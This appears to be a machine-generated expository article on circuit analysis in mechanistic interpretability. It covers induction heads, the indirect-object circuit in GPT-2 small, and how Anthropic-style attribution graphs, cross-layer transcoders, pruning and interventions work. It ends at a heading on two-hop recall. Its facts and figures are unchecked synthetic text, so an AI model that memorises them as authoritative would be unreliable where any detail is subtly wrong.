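# Circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku as teaching examples for circuit analysis

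## Circuit analysis and the examples that taught it

Circuit analysis is an attempt to explain one behaviour of a neural network by finding the parts that produce it and working out how they interact. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse engineers trained networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but seldom understand the mechanisms it produces.

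In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. The best-known cases show how the model recalls a fact in two steps, plans a rhyme, adds two numbers and declines a request. Each comes with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps the model takes on one prompt. Earlier teaching examples came from much smaller systems: an image classifier, two-layer language models, and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Whether the Claude cases have replaced them depends partly on what makes a good teaching example and partly on how much the older ones explained.

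### The parts of a transformer

Claude and GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It gives every candidate token a score, called the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

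Attention heads move information between token positions. A head forms a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head carries over. The resulting weights are the head's attention pattern, which shows which positions it reads from. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

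A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed features as the basic units of neural networks and showed why they are hard to find. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons each respond to five concepts, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

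The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. This can work because a high-dimensional space has room for very many almost perpendicular directions. The overlaps cause interference, but Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the interference stays tolerable when most concepts are absent from most inputs.

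A circuit is a set of parts inside a network, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Olah and colleagues used features as the parts, while the GPT-2 studies used whole attention heads, which are coarser but are already defined by the architecture.

### What makes an example an exemplar

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, used "paradigms" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for scientific achievements that give a research community its model problems and solutions for a time. The word acquired other meanings, and in the postscript to the second edition (1970) he substituted "exemplars" for the sense he cared about most. An exemplar is a solved problem from which students learn how to do a science. Physics students all start with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Keplerian orbits.

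Kuhn thought that such problems teach something the theory does not contain. Students often report that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly and then could not solve the problems at its end. The difficulty goes away when they see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Working scientists also solve problems this way. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then solved the case of a real, extended pendulum by treating it as made up of many of Galileo's point-sized pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's pendulum as a model for the flow of water from an opening.

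The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of an exemplar: it suggests new puzzles, it suggests ways of solving them, and it sets the standard for judging a proposed solution. Behind all of these stands consensus. A solution wins over competing schools, and the methods and assumptions built into it win acceptance along with it. For circuits, Kuhn's account yields three tests:

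1. A student can redo the example.
2. The example shows how to attack new problems.
3. The field agrees that the example is solved.

Agreement is the hardest of these to reach. Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", because researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge results. Four years later, Bereska and Gavves still called the field pre-paradigmatic. Olah and colleagues proposed studying pieces small enough that claims about them could be shown to be wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

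### Curve detectors and induction heads

Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Each responds to a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and others chose them as a test case because artificial curves are simple to draw and because the neurons are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to the image. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and their version behaved much like the original. Redoing the work on the trained network required care because, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports, a later port of the model to another software library had slightly altered one normalisation step, which changed the model's behaviour significantly.

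Induction heads are the simplest example from language models. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Take "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where the likely next word is "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before.
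2. The induction head, in the later layer, works at the second "cat". It matches the current token against those records, and its attention lands on "sat", the token that followed "cat" last time.
3. The induction head copies "sat" towards the output and so raises its logit.

A model with one layer cannot do this, because the second head depends on the first head's output. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so it can be tested on random ones. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences of tokens repeated once, where no memorised phrase could help.

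The same group had shown from the weights that induction heads work this way in two-layer models without MLP layers. The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training, and they graded their own evidence for that claim in large models as only correlational.

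### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Once researchers had identified induction heads, they could look for that mechanism in any model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) started instead with a task in ordinary English and tried to find everything in GPT-2 small that handles it. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". It is called indirect-object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

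They generated the sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, with the two names in either order. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent.

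One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this procedure.

| Head class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", read from the first "John" and write its position |
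| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", read from the token after the first "John" and write the same kind of positional information |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", read from "Mary" and copy it to the output |
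| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Read from names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

#### Knockouts and patching

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues intervened in the model as it ran. Their bluntest intervention was the knockout, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but mention three unrelated people. This removes the information about who appears twice while keeping the grammar. They used the average because setting the output to zero gave noisy results.

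Activation patching replaces an activation with a specific value instead of an average. The researcher runs the model on two sentences, takes the output of some heads from one run, inserts it into the other and recomputes everything downstream. If the answer changes, those heads carried information that affected it. The effect may have reached the answer by any route, though, including through other heads.

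Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the routes. To test whether a head acts directly on the output, they first ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with random names, and stored all the activations. They then reran the original with that head set to its value from the copy and every other head frozen at its original value, and saved the value that reached the output. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them. In a last run, they inserted the saved value and measured how far the logit difference fell. The receiving end can also be the query, key or value of a later head, so the method can trace a circuit backwards one link at a time.

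#### From the output back to the first layers

Wang and colleagues began their search at the output. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, pushed strongly towards the right name, and two, 10.7 and 11.10, pushed against it. The three helpful heads gave the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed names directly through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

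The next step was to find what points these name movers at Mary. Path patching into their queries turned up the four S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by activation patching from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, and found that a sum describes the result well:

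logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

Here S_pos is 1 when the position signal is the original and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 when the name signal is the original, 0 when it is for an unrelated name, and −1 when it is inverted. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals inverted, the measured logit difference was −3.16, and the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

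The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Corrupting the position information in their outputs did at least 88 per cent as much damage as corrupting the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping the positions did less than 8 per cent as much. Induction heads normally copy the token that came next, but here their output indicates a position in the sentence, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

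The researchers discovered the backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over the copying. They guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to damage. The result is awkward for anyone learning the method, because a part may have been active even if removing it does little harm.

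#### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads also made it harder to know when to stop searching, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To run C, they knock out every head outside it. F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness requires that the circuit perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads retain 87 per cent of the model's performance. However, if a model contained two identical circuits running in parallel, an explanation that included only one of them would still pass this test.

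Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads: if a researcher removes the same heads from the circuit C and the model M, their performance should decline together. Testing every subset was infeasible, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole head classes, which gave small differences. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference (coincidentally the same figure as for faithfulness) and a clear failure of the test. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

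Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For every head v there must be some set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, meaning that removing v makes a real difference once the heads in K are gone. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference is 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. Every head passed at a threshold of 1 per cent of the original logit difference, though two of the backup heads only barely did.

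A comparison in the same paper shows that a circuit can do well on the first criterion and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit did. Random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

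The account also led to a testable prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

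### Why these circuits were easy to teach, and what they left out

A student can redo most of this. GPT-2 small is open and small, Wang and colleagues published their code, and the answer is always a single token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent study of where GPT-2 small goes wrong, chose IOI for much the same reasons, adding that the templates vary in controlled ways and that there is a literature to compare against. (Its accuracy figure for the model is 79.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent counts only whether one name outscores the other.)

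The list of parts is also short enough to remember, though the names of the parts seem to have spread more reliably than the mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that describes the main head classes and mentions that tutorials cover them. The answer credits the circuit to Anthropic, but Wang's group worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong name's logit, whereas in the original account they redirect the name movers' attention.

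The example also did well on Kuhn's second test, since researchers applied circuit analysis to other narrow behaviours, including the greater-than comparison in GPT-2. It is less clear that researchers agree the problem is solved, because the circuit failed the hardest version of its discoverers' own completeness test.

The largest omission is the MLP layers. All 26 parts are attention heads, because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP layer, the model's preference between the names reversed. Removing any other single MLP layer had little effect, but removing all the others together brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the later MLP layers jointly do something the task needs. The 87 per cent figure does not reflect this, because every MLP layer was still running when they tested the circuit.

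Treating attention heads as the units of analysis is a further simplification. Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads, like single neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. Researchers had little alternative in the early 2020s. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the team behind the company's 2021 work on transformer circuits had no way to extract features from superposition, so it used matrices to describe what it would more naturally have described with features.

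Model size is another difficulty. Olsson and colleagues warned that many layers and MLPs make exact circuits much harder to identify, and GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

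The tasks also suited circuit analysis. In both the induction and IOI examples, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to find and copy it. Naming the capital of a state that the prompt never mentions also takes stored knowledge, and a list of attention heads that copy tokens would explain little of how the model uses that knowledge.

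## How an attribution graph is built and tested

MLP layers are hard to fit into a circuit because their neurons respond to unrelated concepts and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Patching can show that an MLP layer matters on one sentence, but it reveals little about what the layer does on others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate another feature after the MLP layer. Patching on one sentence would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

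Their solution was the transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method that Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method keeps the core logic of the 2024 work but changes the transcoder, the treatment of errors and the way of cutting a graph down to a readable size.

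### Transcoders

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues computes two things:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, z is the list of feature activations, and TC(x) is the estimate of the layer's output. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. There are far more features than dimensions in x, but only a few are active at once because training penalises the sum of the activations.

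This makes the connection between two features simple to calculate. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product measures how closely the direction i writes matches the direction j reads. It is fixed once training ends, and only z_i depends on the prompt. A researcher can therefore learn something about a feature without reading any text. In a test on GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a feature at random and traced its inputs back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets, without looking at the words of any prompt. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

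### Why the Claude studies used a cross-layer version

A model often writes the same concept to the residual stream at several successive layers. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it. If every layer has its own transcoder (a per-layer transcoder, or PLT), each repetition becomes a separate feature, and the graph contains many near-copies.

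Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, let x^ℓ be the residual stream and y^ℓ the true output of the MLP layer. The encoder computes the activations a^ℓ of the features that belong to layer ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU passes on any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, so a weak response counts as none. The decoder then estimates the MLP output, ŷ^ℓ, from the features of layer ℓ and all the layers before it:

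ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Each feature thus has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training adjusts all of them together to minimise the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

L_MSE, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs, summed over layers. Because the loss covers every layer, the CLT has to match the model's intermediate results as well as its final answer.

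L_sparsity penalizes active features. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strong activation adds little to the penalty, and the total is close to a count of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors, without changing the output. The constant c sets how soon the penalty levels off, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

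The cross-layer design can shorten paths in the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in a chain, which disappeared from the CLT graph. If the original model also works that way, the CLT graph misdescribes it. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the replacement works by the same steps as the original, beyond giving the same output.

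CLTs also take a lot of compute, since each feature needs many decoder vectors. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues expected that PLTs, or even the raw neurons, would still give useful graphs.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

The replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of the MLP layers' outputs and computes attention as usual. An error in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so errors build up. The best replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time.

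To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is tied to that prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators. (A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.)
2. They replace the MLP layers with CLT features but hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.
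3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed.

The activations and logits of this model now match the original's exactly. Step 3 guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even a CLT that reproduced nothing would match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Experiments are needed to test whether the two models also respond alike when something changes.

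Steps 1 and 2 are there to make effects between features linear, meaning that doubling the cause doubles the effect and that separate causes add up. An ordinary transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity:

- **The MLP neurons.** CLT features replace them, and a feature's output is simply its activation times its decoder vectors.
- **The attention patterns.** Computing a pattern is nonlinear. Once the pattern is fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum of values, and the values are linear in the residual stream.
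- **The normalisation.** Dividing by a number that depends on the residual stream is nonlinear, but dividing by a constant is not.

Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, the remaining operations are addition, multiplication by fixed matrices and scaling by fixed numbers. The only nonlinear step left is the JumpReLU inside each feature. With these operations fixed, the graph can trace what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Dunefsky and colleagues had accepted the same limitation.

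### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Feature nodes are active features at particular token positions, so one feature active on two tokens gives two nodes. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, and error nodes represent what the CLT does not explain. Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can show how an error node affected the computation but not what caused it.

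The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

The virtual weight collects every linear route from what s writes to what t reads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. It relates the residual stream at the source's token and layer ℓ to the residual stream at the target's token and layer, with all the nonlinear parts held fixed. It covers routes that run straight along the residual stream and routes that pass through one or more attention heads to reach a different token. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the formula uses the node's whole vector instead.

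These edges account for the target completely. The residual stream that t reads is a sum of everything written earlier: token embeddings, feature outputs, error terms, and whatever the heads have carried over from other positions. To get the target's pre-activation, h_t, which is its value before JumpReLU, the model takes the dot product of that sum with t's encoder vector. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of those is one edge. Hence

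h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

Some versions also give the encoder a bias, which is added to the sum as a constant. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe one such version, an open-source library, in *circuit-tracer*. They point out that linearity lets a single backward pass through the model compute all of a target's incoming edges. Earlier feature-circuit methods switched features off one by one or used rougher estimates.

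### A graph with invented numbers

Suppose a model completes "A ripe strawberry is" with "red". The following graph and its numbers are made up. The graph has only five nodes: the token "strawberry", a "dessert" feature, a "say red" feature, one error node, and the logit for "red".

| Edge | Calculation | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry → dessert | given | 2 | 1 |
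| strawberry → say red | given | 6 | 0.75 |
| dessert → say red | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 | 0.125 |
| error → say red | given | 1 | 0.125 |
| strawberry → red | given | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| say red → red | 6 × 2 | 12 | 0.8 |
| error → red | given | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The "dessert" feature has one incoming edge, so its pre-activation is 2. This is above the JumpReLU threshold, which we set to 1, so the feature's activation is also 2. Its virtual weight to "say red" is −0.5, which makes an edge of −1, so it slightly suppresses "say red". The pre-activation of "say red" is 6 − 1 + 1 = 6, which is also above the threshold. With a virtual weight of 2, "say red" adds 12 to the logit, for a total of 12 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 15.

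#### Influence

The direct edges understate the role of the "strawberry" token. It contributes only 1.5 of the logit directly, but it is also the main reason that "say red" is active. To rank nodes by their effect along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge, so that inhibition counts as much as excitation, and then divide each value by the total going into its target. The resulting shares, shown in the last column of the table, form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source.

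Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. A holds the strengths of all one-step paths, A² those of all two-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The shortcut works for the same reason that 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r) for a small number r. In an attribution graph, the series is finite because information only flows forwards, so no path can loop.

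In the strawberry graph, the row of B for the "red" logit works out as follows:

- **say red:** 0.8, from its direct edge.
- **strawberry:** 0.1 directly, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through "say red", and 0.8 × 0.125 × 1 = 0.1 through "dessert" and then "say red", making 0.8.
- **error node:** 0.1 directly and 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 through "say red", making 0.2.
- **dessert:** 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, all of it through "say red".

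These add up to 1.9 rather than 1 because each path counts toward every node on it. The influences of the two nodes where paths begin, the token and the error node, add up to 1. So a fifth of the influence on this answer starts at the error node, which the graph cannot explain. When a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

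#### Pruning

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined share of the total reaches a threshold. In the example, "say red" and "strawberry" account for 1.6 of the total 1.9, or 84 per cent. Adding the error node brings this to 1.8, or 94.7 per cent. If the threshold is 95 per cent and shares are rounded to the nearest whole per cent, pruning keeps these three nodes and removes "dessert". The pruned graph is easier to read, but it no longer shows that anything inhibited "say red".

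A second pass removes edges. It scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, so a large edge into an unimportant node can still be removed. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes behind roughly 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges behind about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. They chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The threshold strongly affects the graph's size. One graph for an acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7.

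The procedure can also be used on models other than language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same influence matrix, and the same order of nodes before edges, on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

### Supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, and many of them seem to play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer model with a made-up name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", and each responded to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter mattered for this completion, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one supernode, a group of features that a researcher has judged to play the same role on a prompt.

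CLT features are often narrower than the concepts people want to use. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say during" would have to contain different features on different prompts.

The researchers had no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Depending on the claim they wanted to make, they grouped features that respond to similar text, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They generally wanted the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. To draw an arrow between two supernodes, they averaged the input that the target's members receive from the source's members, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside their own group.

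The simplified diagrams therefore contain a good deal of human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure whether their groupings were coherent and left readers to check. They also did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams account for, because they had deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. One safeguard is that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the results of any intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper with the Claude case studies.

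Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Others have since tried:

- Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts written by a language model.
- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, cluster neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they raise or lower. Because earlier grouping had been manual, they first had to decide what a good supernode is. They wanted members with similar roles, no single giant cluster, and no mixing of features with opposite effects on the output.
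- Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, simply give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups.

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the human groups and 81 per cent with the automatic groups closest to them in size. On a similar test with text samples, the human and automatic groups scored equally well. These tests measure whether a group has a clear common theme, which is easier to achieve than a correct account of the group's role. The language model was not given the graph's edges, and on arithmetic prompts its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

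### Testing a graph with interventions

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and observe how other features and the output change.

Intervening on a CLT feature is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. The obvious method, adding or subtracting its decoder vector at each of those layers while the model runs, can overstate the feature's effect. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the change at layer 2 is part of what causes the change at layer 3. Adding both changes by hand would count that part twice, and over many layers the excess could become large.

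Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They choose a range of layers. The last one is the intervention layer.
2. For each layer in the range, they take the MLP output from the normal run and adjust it by the change in what the feature writes there. Multiplying an activation a by M, for instance, adds (M − 1) × a times the decoder vector.
3. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, so that no MLP layer in the range can react to the change.
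4. After the intervention layer, the original MLP layers run freely on the altered residual stream.

In *Circuit Tracing* the attention patterns also stay at their original values throughout.

Part of an intervention's result is certain in advance. In the strawberry graph, multiplying the "dessert" activation by −1 changes it from 2 to −2. If "say red" reads at or before the intervention layer, only the contribution from "dessert" changes in its input. Multiplying the change of −4 by the virtual weight of −0.5 gives 2, so the pre-activation of "say red" must rise from 6 to 8. This is certain because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the validation is trivial in such cases.

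The graph also predicts that the logit for "red" will rise by 4, since "say red" has a virtual weight of 2 to the output. This prediction can fail because the original MLP layers compute the response beyond the intervention layer, and their outputs need not match what the CLT's decoder vectors would have produced. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh a real direct effect, or a multi-step effect in the graph may not exist in the original model. They rely most on changes in the model's output, which are simple to interpret and free of these artefacts.

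In the acronym case, the 18-layer model behaved much as the graph predicted. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened the features for saying "DA". But the researchers had some freedom in getting such results. They tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the logit. They usually changed whole supernodes at once, and they often had to set activations to a negative multiple of the original value because setting them to zero did too little. Suppressing the "say _A" supernode, which contained a single feature, had only a minor effect at −1 times its normal activation and a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention has to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but it also means that a successful intervention is much better evidence for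 the direction of an arrow than for its size.

A student who repeats these experiments with the *circuit-tracer* library may run a different test without noticing, because the library uses iterative patching by default, though it also offers constrained patching. Iterative patching recomputes the CLT features within the range after each change, so knock-on effects can appear there too. Ameisen and colleagues thought it less suitable for checking a particular edge, because repeated encoding and decoding lets errors cascade.

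### Beyond one prompt: global weights

An attribution graph holds for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would like a map of connections that holds for every prompt, and they concede that a local graph falls short of it. Transcoders offer a starting point because, as in the 2024 method, part of each connection is independent of the text. For two CLT features this global virtual weight is

V_st = (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ}) · W_enc,t

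It covers only the direct route along the residual stream. Routes through attention heads depend on the attention patterns, which change from prompt to prompt.

These weights are subject to interference because millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some overlap between what one writes and what the other reads. Two features may have a large weight between them but never be active on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games. They also checked a sample of weights against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

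One remedy is to look only at features that are active in a narrow domain, which worked well for addition. Another is to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. In another invented example, a source with a virtual weight of 4 that is never active alongside the target gets a TWERA of 0, while a source with a virtual weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 6 by this measure gets 3. Reordering the game feature's connections by TWERA removed many of the unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

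The correction is strong enough to move some connections with tiny virtual weights near the top of the list because the two features often occur together. The ranking then reflects the text more than the network's weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero however strong the connection is. Attribution graphs can also miss inhibition because by default they include only active features. A researcher who suspects that a suppressed feature matters has to add it by hand, or find it by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the feature is active.

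## Two-hop recall: the capital of the state containing Dallas

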